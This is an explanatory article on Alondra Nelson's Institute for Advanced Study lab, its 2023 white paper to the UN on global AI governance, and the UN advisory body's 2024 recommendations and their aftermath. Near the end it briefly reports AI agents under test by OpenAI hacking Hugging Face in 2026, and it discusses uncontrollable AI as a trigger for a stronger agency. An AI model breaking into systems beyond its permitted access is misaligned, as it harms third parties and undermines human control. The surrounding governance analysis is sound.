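# Alondra Nelson, Her Lab at the Institute for Advanced Study and the UN Advisory Body on AI

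## Nelson, her lab and its 2023 advice to the United Nations

Alondra Nelson is an American sociologist of science and technology who directs the Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, New Jersey. In 2023 and 2024 she sat on the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary group of 39 people set up to recommend how countries could govern AI together. The advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. A month before the advisory body first met, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, a group of experts the Institute had convened through Nelson's lab, sent the United Nations a white paper on the same subject, *Recommendations to the United Nations on Global AI Governance* (2023).

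Seventeen people signed the white paper, while all 39 members of the advisory body, most of whom had no connection with the lab, produced the final report. The two documents are easy to confuse because Nelson put her name to both and the lab's list, the Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications*, includes both.

Nelson's earlier research was on genetics, race and medicine. Its common argument, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Alondra Nelson*, is that institutions shape science and technology, and that public authorities can therefore hold both to account. From 2021 to 2023 she worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, serving as acting director for part of that time. There she led the writing of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five principles and matching practices for protecting the public when companies and agencies use automated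 systems. Most of the Blueprint had no legal force, according to the notes to the podcast *What Biden’s Top A.I. Thinker Concluded We Should Do*.

### The lab and its working group

Nelson left the White House in February 2023 and went back to Princeton. Her lab studies how new fields of science and technology, including genomics, AI and space exploration, affect people's civil, political and social rights. The Institute and private foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Sloan, fund the work.

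Several members of the AI Policy and Governance Working Group spoke at a public event on 6 June 2023, and six days later 21 members signed the group's first submission, *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, had asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. The group recommended that developers test their systems before and after release, that qualified outsiders get access to those systems, and that developers disclose the results in standard forms.

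In Civic Science Fellows' *Centering the Humanity in Technology* (2025), Christine Custis, a computer scientist at the lab who helps plan the group's meetings, says that the group at first mainly responded to governments but later wanted to set strategy "instead of just reacting". The group wrote its white paper for the United Nations in that early period, in response to a UN call for papers. Each formal meeting combines private sessions with workshops open to the public.

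### How the UN set up the advisory body

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had proposed a body of this kind in 2020 in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page summary of the plan, gives three purposes, which are to help countries build and use AI, to include those left out of global discussions, and to use AI to advance the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The original proposal was for a board of institutions. CADE's *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body*, a news item on the Roadmap, lists them as member states, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups.

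By the time Guterres acted on the proposal in 2023, the UN was looking for individuals. Anyone could nominate themselves or another expert until 31 August, and governments could also nominate people. An early notice, the United Nations' *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, described a body of up to 32 experts. Guterres chose 39, from 33 countries, and announced their names on 26 October 2023. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports more than 2,000 nominations.

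The terms of reference provided for 38 members from governments, companies, civil society and universities, plus a "member Secretary", all serving in a personal capacity. The member Secretary was almost certainly Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian disarmament ambassador who had been Guterres's Envoy on Technology since June 2022. The advisory body's small, donor-funded secretariat worked in Gill's office, and the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists a country beside every name except his.

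Guterres gave the group a year, with two deadlines. It had to deliver a high-level analysis of the options for governing AI internationally by the end of December 2023 and a second report by the end of August 2024. The second report could include detailed recommendations for the functions, form and timetable of "a new international agency". But the terms leaned towards using existing institutions. The members had to avoid duplicating existing forums, work through existing UN bodies where they could, and respect the prerogatives of states, regions and industry.

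The US government nominated Nelson through the State Department, but like every other member, she served in her personal capacity and did not speak for her government. The press releases were unclear about this. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Alondra Nelson Named to U.N. High-Level Advisory Body on AI* (2023) calls her the "United States representative" in its first sentence and mentions the personal capacity only in its last. The Center for American Progress' *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Named as U.S. Member of New U.N. Advisory Body* (2023), from a Washington think tank where she was a senior fellow, more accurately calls her "a U.S. member", but in it the think tank's president praised her as the right person "to represent American interests".

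The UN advisory body had no designated American seat. Its list of members has three people under the United States: Nelson, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Vilas Dhar, who runs a philanthropic foundation. Nelson did write as an American when addressing Americans. Two days before the UN announcement, her *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (2023) listed among the country's points of agreement that "we should set the international standards for AI". Her place on the advisory body did not give her a mandate to pursue that aim for the US government.

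### The call for papers and the September event

Before the advisory body's first meeting, Gill's office asked for papers of about 2,000 words on the main issues in global AI governance, current efforts and possible models. According to the notice, the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, a planning committee would read the papers and use them, with attribution, as background for the members. The working group's submission was one of many, including ECNL's *Our vision for global AI governance*. It is dated 30 September 2023, the day of the deadline.

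Ten days earlier, Nelson had led a public discussion of the same questions in Manhattan. The announcement, the New York Public Library's *Building the World We Want* (2023), names the Institute and the working group as partners and lists four other speakers:

- Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries
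- Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel laureate
- Olatunbosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister for the digital economy
- Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who had advised President Biden on competition policy

Their agenda covered shared regulation, the alignment of democratic countries' laws, the distribution of AI's benefits, the spread of dangerous systems and the concentration of power. The event influenced the white paper at least to some extent, because the signatories thank all four speakers by name for "sharing their insights". They also thank Alex Pascal and two of the lab's listed affiliates, Tatiana Carayannis and Marie-Therese Png.

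### What the white paper asked for

The white paper, a letter to Gill, starts from the view that no single institution can "solve" the governance of AI. The signatories asked for a framework that would use existing institutions, let countries with different rules work together, and add new bodies only to fill identified gaps.

They favoured existing institutions mostly because building a global organisation takes years, and AI was spreading faster than that. They thought the world already had enough principles, which international bodies had been issuing for nearly a decade, and needed concrete steps for carrying them out. They pointed to work under way at the OECD, the G7, the African Union, the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative) and the Partnership on AI (a non-profit coalition that includes companies). As an immediate milestone, they wanted a review of international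 organisations to establish which could extend their mandates to AI. They recommended then giving those with the capacity the money and authority to do so.

The white paper's signatories also wanted the needs of the Global South to come first, but several of the forums they recommended have few or no members from there, a difficulty the paper does not resolve. The advisory body later found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives, which included texts from the OECD, the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI. The working group mainly proposed economic measures for poorer countries: training, infrastructure, foreign investment, and advance market commitments, in which buyers promise to purchase a product before it exists. It called for "meaningful input" from the people whom AI affects most, but did not name a forum in which they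 would give it.

### Policy interoperability

The most distinctive idea in the white paper is policy interoperability, meaning arrangements that let countries with different AI rules recognise one another's assessments and cooperate without passing identical laws. The signatories compared it to an application programming interface (API), a published set of rules by which one program can request something from another. The programs can run quite different code as long as their requests and replies follow the agreed form. Similarly, each country would keep its own AI law and agree with others on the form of the assessments they exchange. The working group cited the mutual recognition clause in free trade agreements as its precedent.

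To illustrate how such a clause might work, suppose a company in country A sells software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Country A requires a laboratory test before sale and allows the share of urgent cases the software misses to differ by at most 5 percentage points between any two groups of patients. Country B requires no licence before sale, but its hospitals must hold a test report before they use such software, and its limit is 3 percentage points.

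The laboratory in country A finds that the software misses 6% of urgent cases in one group and 10% in another. The gap is 4 points, so country A allows the sale. Under mutual recognition, a hospital in country B accepts that laboratory's report instead of having to commission a second test, and applies its own country's limit, which the software fails. If the company then reduces the 10% to 8%, the gap falls to 2 points, and one new test allows it to sell the software in both countries. The company avoids paying for duplicate tests, and neither country changes its law.

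In this example, country B accepts only country A's measurement. It could also accept country A's approval, but then the 4-point software would go into its hospitals and its stricter limit would mean little. The working group seems to have wanted countries to accept only each other's measurements, since it said that jurisdictions should set their own thresholds for fairness, responsibility and safety above a common core of commitments. But it also wrote of "mutual recognition of AI policies", which could mean accepting approvals too.

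Even the modest version works only if both countries trust the test. They have to agree on what counts as an urgent case and a missed one, and on who is competent to do the measuring. If the tests are weak, mutual recognition would spread their weaknesses from one country to the next. In its June submission to the Commerce Department, the working group wrote that current evaluation practices could not yet give "credible assurance in many settings", and that the market for AI auditing was still small and new. The white paper, three months later, does not return to the problem.

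### The aviation model

The signatories used the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, as a model for a worldwide version. Experts from governments and industry develop ICAO's safety standards. ICAO audits how states apply them, and states also conduct their own audits. As a result, a plane from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit, and a state that falls below the standard risks losing access to foreign markets. The working group suggested a "Policy Interoperability Framework" that would work similarly for AI and include rules for recognising other countries' policies.

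A month earlier, Gill and Marwala (2023), in *UN’s António Guterres convenes critical body to debate global governance*, had named ICAO as one possible model for a new UN entity on AI. The working group used ICAO as a model for a procedure instead, which better suited its reluctance to found new institutions. But ICAO's audits depend on a permanent, staffed agency backed by a treaty, and the white paper does not specify who would run the equivalent for AI.

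The advisory body's final report later called ICAO an "imperfect analogy". Aircraft technology is well established, civilian flying is easy to separate from military flying, and a network of national regulators already applies the rules. Civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI are much harder to separate.

### Gap analysis and the UN's subjects

The working group believed that anyone proposing a new UN entity for AI should have a theory of the gap it would fill. If the gap was not obvious, the UN could first catalogue the gaps and overlaps in AI governance by theme, then survey what existing organisations were doing under each theme, and finally assess where its own expertise and mandates could add the most.

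For example, the catalogue would record the risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, along with any related rules. The survey for this risk would cover institutions including the World Health Organization and the meetings of states under the Biological Weapons Convention. Both steps would come before anyone asked whether a new entity could do something that these could not. The procedure puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the new entity. But the signatories treated it more as a habit of mind than a fixed requirement, and thought a formal analysis would be unnecessary in many cases.

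They did name the subjects that they thought suited the UN:

- international security, cybersecurity and biosecurity
- the integrity of information and threats to democratic processes
- human rights, consumer protection and privacy
- economic development and security
- climate, energy and the environment
- global health and pandemics

National authorities would keep oversight of AI in national infrastructure. The list covers most of what the UN does, although the white paper describes it as a "targeted focus". The white paper does not rank the items, so an official with a limited budget would not learn from it where to begin.

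### The signatories and the advisory body

Some of that breadth probably comes from the range of people who had to agree. Dorothy Chou worked at Google DeepMind and Helen Toner at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Janet Haven led the research institute Data & Society. Deborah Raji had worked with the Algorithmic Justice League to expose bias in AI products already in use, according to the CITRIS Policy Lab's *Tech Policy Summit Speaker Headshots Bios* (2024). Jaan Tallinn had co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival. People with such different worries often treat each other as rivals for attention, but this group signed a common statement that "present-day harms and neglected risks on the horizon" both needed urgent action. All 17 signed in a personal capacity. Eleven had also signed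 the June submission; Tallinn and Haven were among the six who had not.

Guterres named Nelson and Tallinn to the advisory body 26 days after the date on the white paper, along with Gill, to whom they had addressed it. The white paper is unlikely to have won Nelson or Tallinn a seat, since public nominations had closed a month before they signed it. But both joined with a written position on whether the UN needed new institutions for AI. The Institute for Advanced Study's *AI Policy and Governance Working Group* lists Marietje Schaake, a Stanford policy specialist who became one of the advisory body's two rapporteurs, as a member of the working group, though she had not signed the white paper.

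## How the advisory body reached its seven recommendations

The 39 members first met online on 27 October 2023, the day after Guterres announced their names, and had about nine weeks to write their first report. They met in person in New York in December 2023, Geneva in March 2024 and Singapore in May 2024, according to a United Nations timeline. Between these meetings, they worked in five groups, on opportunities, risks, interoperability, norms and values, and international institutions.

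### From the interim report to the final one

The UN AI Advisory Body's *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) does not propose any particular new institution. It gives five principles for whatever governments might build. AI governance should:

- include all countries and benefit everyone
- serve the public interest
- develop in step with rules for data, including shared public data
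- be universal and networked, with companies, academics and civil society taking part alongside governments
- rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other agreed commitments, such as the Sustainable Development Goals

The members also described seven functions, from the mildest, studying where AI is heading, to the hardest, holding states and companies to rules. They thought regular scientific assessments would take 6 to 12 months to set up, but enforcement or an emergency response would take 36. They left the choice of institutions for later so that it would be based on the functions.

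Some organisations that replied asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". The US government, whose comments appear with the UN AI Advisory Body report, thought any new panel, fund or partnership premature. It argued that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, had succeeded because climate scientists already agreed on a good deal, while AI researchers did not. It said a similar panel on AI would only record the intuitions of the experts the UN chose. The advisory body still recommended a panel and a fund.

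In 2024, the members held 18 "deep dives", sessions on single subjects such as health, education and children, with more than 500 experts in all. They received over 250 written submissions from more than 150 organisations and 100 individuals. They also counted more than 40 meetings with governments, UN bodies and others. The United Nations' press release, *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), lists over 50 meetings and more than 2,000 participants in total.

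Commenters complained that the interim report had too little on how companies obtain and use training data, and the final report has a recommendation on that subject. That result of the consultations is fairly easy to trace. Otherwise, the totals show how many people the members heard from, but not whose arguments changed the text.

The final report, which the United Nations published on 19 September 2024, is a "majority consensus", and according to a note at the front, members did not have to endorse every point. The note names no dissenters. One passage in the report mentions that "some Advisory Body members", whom it does not name, thought that AI trained on a person's own data might be a turning point for human beings. A sentence in the report is therefore weak evidence of what Nelson, or any other member, personally thinks.

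### The risk survey

Between 13 and 25 May 2024, Gill's office polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries for the advisory body. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. The table gives the six harms that worried them most and the two that worried them least.

| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
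|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information | 78% |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised groups | 67% |
| State uses that harm individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% |
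| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

The organisers drew up the invitation list from the networks of Gill's office and the members, including people who had attended the deep dives, and invited more experts during the poll to improve representation. The United Nations report calls the result a "strong, balanced global sample". It may well be balanced by region, but the organisers did not choose respondents at random. People whom UN officials and their advisers already know may share a view of which risks matter, so the 78% is not an estimate of opinion among AI experts in general or the public. The order at the top of the table also means little, since the four points between first and third place amount to about 14 people.

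The question also measured only concern, which mixes how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Someone who thought a loss of control over AI would be disastrous but unlikely within 18 months could have given almost any answer.

The survey is better evidence of what worried the people the UN was consulting and how much they differed. Answers varied by region and gender, which the members took as a reason to include more countries in any future risk assessment. The views date from May 2024, and the 18 months the survey asked about ended in November 2025. The low figures for unintended harms are probably the most outdated. Some respondents still expected AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, to arrive in 2025.

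### The vulnerability-based approach

The members thought trying to write a complete and permanent list of AI risks was a "fool's errand". They preferred a vulnerability-based approach, which sorts risks by who or what could be harmed instead of by type of technology or hazard. They hoped this would lead policymakers to ask who is at risk, where, and who should be held accountable.

Their main example was children. If a school buys an AI tutor, a government that sorts risks by type might send the tutor's data collection to a privacy regulator and its wrong answers to an education ministry, while nobody deals with its habit-forming design. A government that starts from the child can consider all three problems together and decide what the school and the company each have to do about them. The measures from the deep dives on this subject include child impact assessments, strict data protection,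 a ban on using children as subjects for AI experiments, and a say for children in how companies design the products.

The approach works well for a group as distinct as children, but it is harder to apply to harms that would affect everyone at once. The members' own categories also don't follow it consistently. They group risks under individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment, but the entries include intellectual property and the overuse of AI, neither of which is a vulnerable group. The survey's 14 items, which the organisers based on an earlier version of these categories, are also mostly kinds of harm rather than groups of people. A separate question asked who was most likely to suffer. Of the 188 people who gave a usable answer, 46 named the Global South and 43 named marginalised communities.

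### Three gaps

The members found hundreds of existing guides, frameworks and principles on AI. They argued that the problem was who had helped write them, how they fitted together and whether anyone carried them out. They called these the representation, coordination and implementation gaps.

For the representation gap, they looked at seven international initiatives from outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
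- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the Global Partnership on AI's ministerial declaration (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the declaration from the Bletchley AI summit (2023)
- the ministerial statement from the Seoul AI summit (2024)

Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 were party to none of them. These included 48 of the 54 African countries, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. They also included only one of the 23 Eastern European countries and none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states.

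The members also stressed that only seven countries were party to all seven initiatives. This is less informative, because those countries are the members of the G7 and one of the initiatives is a G7 statement, which only they could issue. The figure of 118 would be the same without the G7 statement, since the G7 countries all belong to the other six initiatives. But it only measures participation in initiatives outside the UN. The members left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, and did not count a country as taking part merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union.

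The coordination gap exists both outside and inside the UN. No global mechanism connects the standards bodies, research efforts and training programmes outside it. Within the UN system, the advisory body's members listed 27 legal instruments and other documents that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and another 29 documents written specifically about AI, none of them binding. UN agencies had produced these documents one subject at a time, without an overall strategy.

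The implementation gap is the difference between what governments have promised and what they can do. None of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters was in a developing country. The members conceded that this was a rough measure, because most such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs. They also looked at existing funding, including the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which had opened a stream for digital transformation in 2023 and used it to finance a single project, worth $250,000. The members thought that a serious effort to build AI capacity in poorer countries would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services.

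### The seven recommendations

An overview chart in the final report matches its recommendations to the three gaps. In the text, the members also named the gaps for the scientific panel, the policy dialogue, the capacity network and the fund, and the table follows their wording. For the other three recommendations, the table is based on the problem each would tackle.

| Recommendation | Main task | Gap |
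|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties | Representation, coordination |
| 2. Policy dialogue | Bring governments and other parties together twice a year | Representation, coordination |
| 3. AI standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards, and identify missing ones | Coordination |
| 4. Capacity development network | Link training centres that share expertise, computing power and data | Coordination, implementation |
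| 5. Global fund for AI | Pay for computing, data and tools in countries that cannot get them otherwise | Coordination, implementation |
| 6. Global AI data framework | Agree on definitions, standards and model contracts for training data | Coordination, implementation |
| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and coordinate the UN's own work on AI | Coordination |

The scientific panel would start with 30 to 50 unpaid experts, serving in a personal capacity for an initial three to five years. Besides the annual report, it would publish quarterly digests on uses of AI for development and special reports on new risks. It would mostly collect and interpret other people's research. The advisory body's members wanted it to report where researchers agreed and where more research was needed. This partly meets the American objection, because a panel with that task can be useful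 before a consensus exists, but it does not address the worry that everything would depend on who chose the experts.

The policy dialogue would take place alongside existing UN meetings. Governments would lead one part of each session, and companies and civil society would contribute to the other. Participants could compare national rules, discuss the panel's findings and voluntarily report serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed a government agency. The dialogue could not require anyone to change a law. The panel and the dialogue are the two recommendations that the General Assembly acted on in August 2025, according to the United Nations.

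The advisory body proposed the standards exchange in response to the rapid growth in AI standards. By mid-2024, the main international standards bodies had adopted 117 standards related to AI, up from 3 in 2018, yet common terms such as "fairness" and "transparency" still had no agreed definition. The exchange would bring those bodies together with companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel, but the UN would not write standards of its own.

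The capacity network would connect UN-affiliated centres, ideally at least one or two in each region, where officials could learn to govern AI and researchers could get computing time. The fund would collect money and donated services from governments and companies and pass much of this on through the network. The fund was meant to "put a floor under the AI divide", and the members were careful not to promise poor countries computing power that even rich ones struggled to buy.

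A second survey gives some support to this part of the plan. About 70 experts rated 13 obstacles to poorer countries benefiting from AI. They rated weak technological infrastructure highest, at 4.46 out of 5, and a lack of international governance and common standards lowest, at 3.71. These ratings favour the network and the fund over the dialogue and the standards exchange, at least as ways of helping poorer countries. But the survey closed on 21 August 2024, four weeks before publication, so it probably illustrated the recommendations more than it shaped them.

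The data framework would begin with an existing agency, such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model laws for commerce. The framework would set common standards for recording where training data comes from and offer model contracts for sharing data across borders, but it would create no new rights over data. Finally, the AI office would be small, report to the Secretary-General and borrow some of its staff from other parts of the UN.

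### How the result compares with the white paper

The lab's working group had wanted the UN to rely on existing institutions and add new ones only where it could identify a gap. The advisory body followed that order, at least in form, by first describing the gaps and then proposing ways to fill them.

But the working group had suggested going through AI governance theme by theme and asking what existing organisations were already doing about each. The advisory body's three gaps are much broader, and it was uneven in how it considered existing organisations. On money, it looked at the Joint SDG Fund and a World Bank programme before concluding that neither had the mandate and scale for AI. On science, it named several existing efforts as partners for the panel, including an assessment of advanced AI that the British government had commissioned. It argued for a new panel mainly because more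 countries needed to be involved, but it spent little time on whether one of those efforts could expand to include them.

Both documents aim for interoperability, but they differ on method. The working group's white paper proposed that countries recognise each other's assessments, as they do in aviation safety. None of the advisory body's seven recommendations includes mutual recognition. The policy dialogue would help governments understand each other's rules, and the standards exchange would help them agree on terms and measurements. Countries would need both before they could trust a foreign test report, so the advisory body's proposals are best seen as groundwork for mutual recognition.

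The final report goes further than the white paper on new institutions. It stops short of recommending a new agency but proposes seven new structures, all "light" in the sense of having small staffs or no power over governments. The white paper did not propose a global fund, a standards exchange or a central AI office.

The similarities can be explained without Nelson. Under the advisory body's terms of reference, members already had to avoid duplication and use existing UN bodies. The US government made much the same points in its comments, asking for a rigorous assessment of gaps and for stronger existing institutions. Businesses had complained during the consultations that inconsistent standards raised their costs, which is reason enough to care about interoperability. Gill had received the white paper and sat among the members, so they could easily have read it, but this shows only that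 it could have influenced them.

### Nelson's own part

There is little public evidence of what Nelson contributed to the final report. The interim report lists the five working groups but not their members, and the advisory body's members say the final report "has many authors". The best evidence is a panel discussion at the UN on 21 September 2024, two days after publication and just before the Summit of the Future, where world leaders were due to adopt an agreement on digital cooperation. Bremmer chaired the panel, and Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* (2024) includes a rough transcript.

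Nelson argued there that AI needed a different kind of multilateralism from nuclear non-proliferation. States or utilities often own nuclear technology, but private companies do most AI research, so governments cannot settle the matter among themselves. Bremmer then asked what her agenda would be if she were in charge of carrying out the recommendations. She began with process, saying that the people AI affects needed "a seat at this table", whether or not they had doctorates in computer science. This is close to the white paper's call for "meaningful input" from the same people, and suggests that she had kept the idea over the past year.

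Her other priority was the science. "We actually don't know enough about these systems", she told the audience, adding that a few people held much of the existing knowledge. She wanted the scientific panel to complement existing work on AI safety and to write for the public as well as for governments. The final report names the public as one of the panel's three audiences, though nothing indicates whether she was responsible for that. Five days later she and 20 others signed the Manhattan Declaration, a call for more inclusive scientific cooperation on AI. The other signatories included the advisory body's co-chairs, James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, Spain's former secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”* reported the signing.

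Manyika recalled that several members, mostly from the Global South, had asked colleagues to add "missed uses" to the discussion of risk, meaning the harm of going without a useful technology. Bremmer saw this as a chance to create markets. Nelson offered what she called a "slight push back". She agreed that people in poorer countries had told the advisory body they did not want to be left out, but said they had also raised the climate, the mining of critical minerals and the labour that goes into training data.

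The final report's analysis counts the heavy use of energy, water and minerals among the risks of AI, and mentions working conditions in data annotation. But none of the seven recommendations, as worded, refers to energy, minerals or labour. Nelson may have wanted more on these subjects than the majority did, or she may only have been correcting the panel's cheerful tone. Manyika's story links "missed uses" to a particular set of members, but no comparable account exists for anything Nelson proposed.

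Later sources add little. *What the UN sees in AI*, a news report on the panel by GZERO Media, the company Bremmer founded, names Nelson as a speaker but gives only other people's views. Her article *Reflections from the United Nations AI Advisory Body* (2025), adapted from a January 2025 talk, mostly restates the principles and recommendations. She adds that nothing inherent in deep learning, the technique behind current AI, makes its benefits inevitable, a point she had also made on the panel. She does not say what she argued for in the meetings or whether she disagreed with any part of the result.

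## The agency the report did not propose and what governments adopted

Guterres had invited the advisory body to recommend a new international agency for AI, but its members decided against it. Their consultations had convinced them that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

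The lack of appetite is a political obstacle, and it would exist even if the world badly needed an agency. The missing case is an odder reason, because the terms of reference gave the members themselves the chance to make it. They went as far as listing what an agency could do:

- set standards for AI safety
- monitor systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights
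- investigate reports of incidents and misuse
- verify that states keep their obligations
- coordinate emergency responses and remedies
- promote peaceful uses of AI

The report did not estimate the cost or explain how an inspector would check whether a company's model complied, so governments had no detailed proposal to accept or reject.

### Lessons from older institutions

The members compared AI with several fields that already have international bodies, more to see which functions a body for AI might borrow than to find the best match.

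The best-known comparison is with nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency rests on a bargain in which states share the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology and promise not to turn it into weapons. According to the United Nations report, 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements. The agency inspects and monitors these states, and a state that cheats risks action by the Security Council. The members concluded that severe risks need international monitoring and that good norms alone are not enough.

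The comparison fails because inspectors would have to find different things. Nuclear programmes use specific materials and well-defined processes, largely under state control, and a nuclear weapon is expensive to build and difficult to hide. The members expected AI weapons to be neither. Their comparison does not distinguish between finished models and the training that produces them. It is convincing for a finished model, which anyone with access can copy, but less so for training the most capable models, which takes large data centres full of specialised chips that an inspector could count.

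The lab's white paper had favoured civil aviation as a model, which the final report treats as imperfect but useful. States enforce international aviation standards mainly by controlling access to their own markets, so no central authority has to police every airline. The same method could work for AI wherever a company wants to sell abroad. It would do little about a system that a company uses only internally or that an army builds for itself.

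CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a model for sharing resources because its members pool money, talent and equipment. The advisory body thought it a better precedent for AI than an early plan to pool nuclear fuel, which had failed. But CERN does experimental research in basic physics, and the advisory body thought AI needed a more distributed approach. It applied the idea to its capacity network, which it described as a "distributed-CERN" with centres in many regions. CERN does not regulate physics research elsewhere, so it is not a model for enforcement.

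The advisory body's members drew on two financial institutions that work without a treaty, and admired both for adapting quickly. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members review one another's performance, and countries and companies that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to warn of risks to the whole financial system.

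The members' own findings suggest a weakness in the financial model that they did not name. Small groups of large economies founded both financial bodies, and the advisory body had criticised AI governance for leaving most countries out. Peer pressure also works best on a country that depends on other countries' banks, and a government whose companies lead in AI has less to lose from a bad review.

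### The conditions for reconsidering

If the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated, the members thought, governments might need a stronger institution after all. They suggested three developments that could justify starting work on one:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
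- signs of "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the systems of 2024

These are descriptions rather than measurable thresholds, and the members assigned no one to decide whether one had been crossed. Member states would decide whether to begin a formal process. The advisory body cited the control of chemical weapons as a precedent, which began with the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and led to a full convention in 1993. It accepted that AI might move too fast for such a slow process, and that waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late. It therefore proposed that the scientific panel keep watch and commission research on the question.

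AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between May and July 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The UN's new scientific panel concluded that stopping the agents did not guarantee that people can reliably control such systems. That conclusion is relevant to the first condition, though the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. The case is less relevant to the second condition because investigators could trace the agents to OpenAI.

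The idea of an agency has since gained some support. In September 2026 a candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons, as Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported. At that month's General Assembly debate, 128 of the 194 delegations mentioned AI in their speeches, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). But in the same debate President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Without the United States, an enforcement agency would have no authority over many of the companies it most needed to inspect.

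### The Global Digital Compact

On 22 September 2024, three days after the advisory body published its final report, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact at the Summit of the Future. The Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that covers subjects from internet access to data. In its chapter on AI, governments committed to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. These commitments matched the advisory body's first two recommendations.

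Diplomats had been negotiating the Compact for months before the advisory body's final report appeared, and drafts from the spring of 2024 already included both a panel and a dialogue. The interim report, which had described regular scientific assessment as a function for international institutions, could have influenced those drafts. The final report could not, but it gave governments a more detailed design to work from when they settled the terms. Leila Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the "direct product" of the advisory body's recommendation, a claim the dates support only in part.

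### The scientific panel

Settling those terms took another eleven months. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, establishing the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, saw the consensus as a sign that the UN was still relevant, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, warned that the bloc still wanted help building AI capacity, despite its flexibility in the talks.

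The panel has 40 members, in the middle of the range the advisory body had suggested. They serve in a personal capacity for three years and produce an annual report and briefs on emerging issues. Governments added two limits. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they cover only non-military uses of AI. The second limit is large because armed conflict ranked near the top of the advisory body's risk survey.

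More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres proposed the list of members. The previous summer's consensus ended on 12 February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

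Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped to run a state-owned bank. The United States objected to the whole project. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, and wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. In its comments on the interim report, the US government had argued that a panel was premature because the science was unsettled, but by 2026 it was arguing that the UN had no legitimate role in AI.

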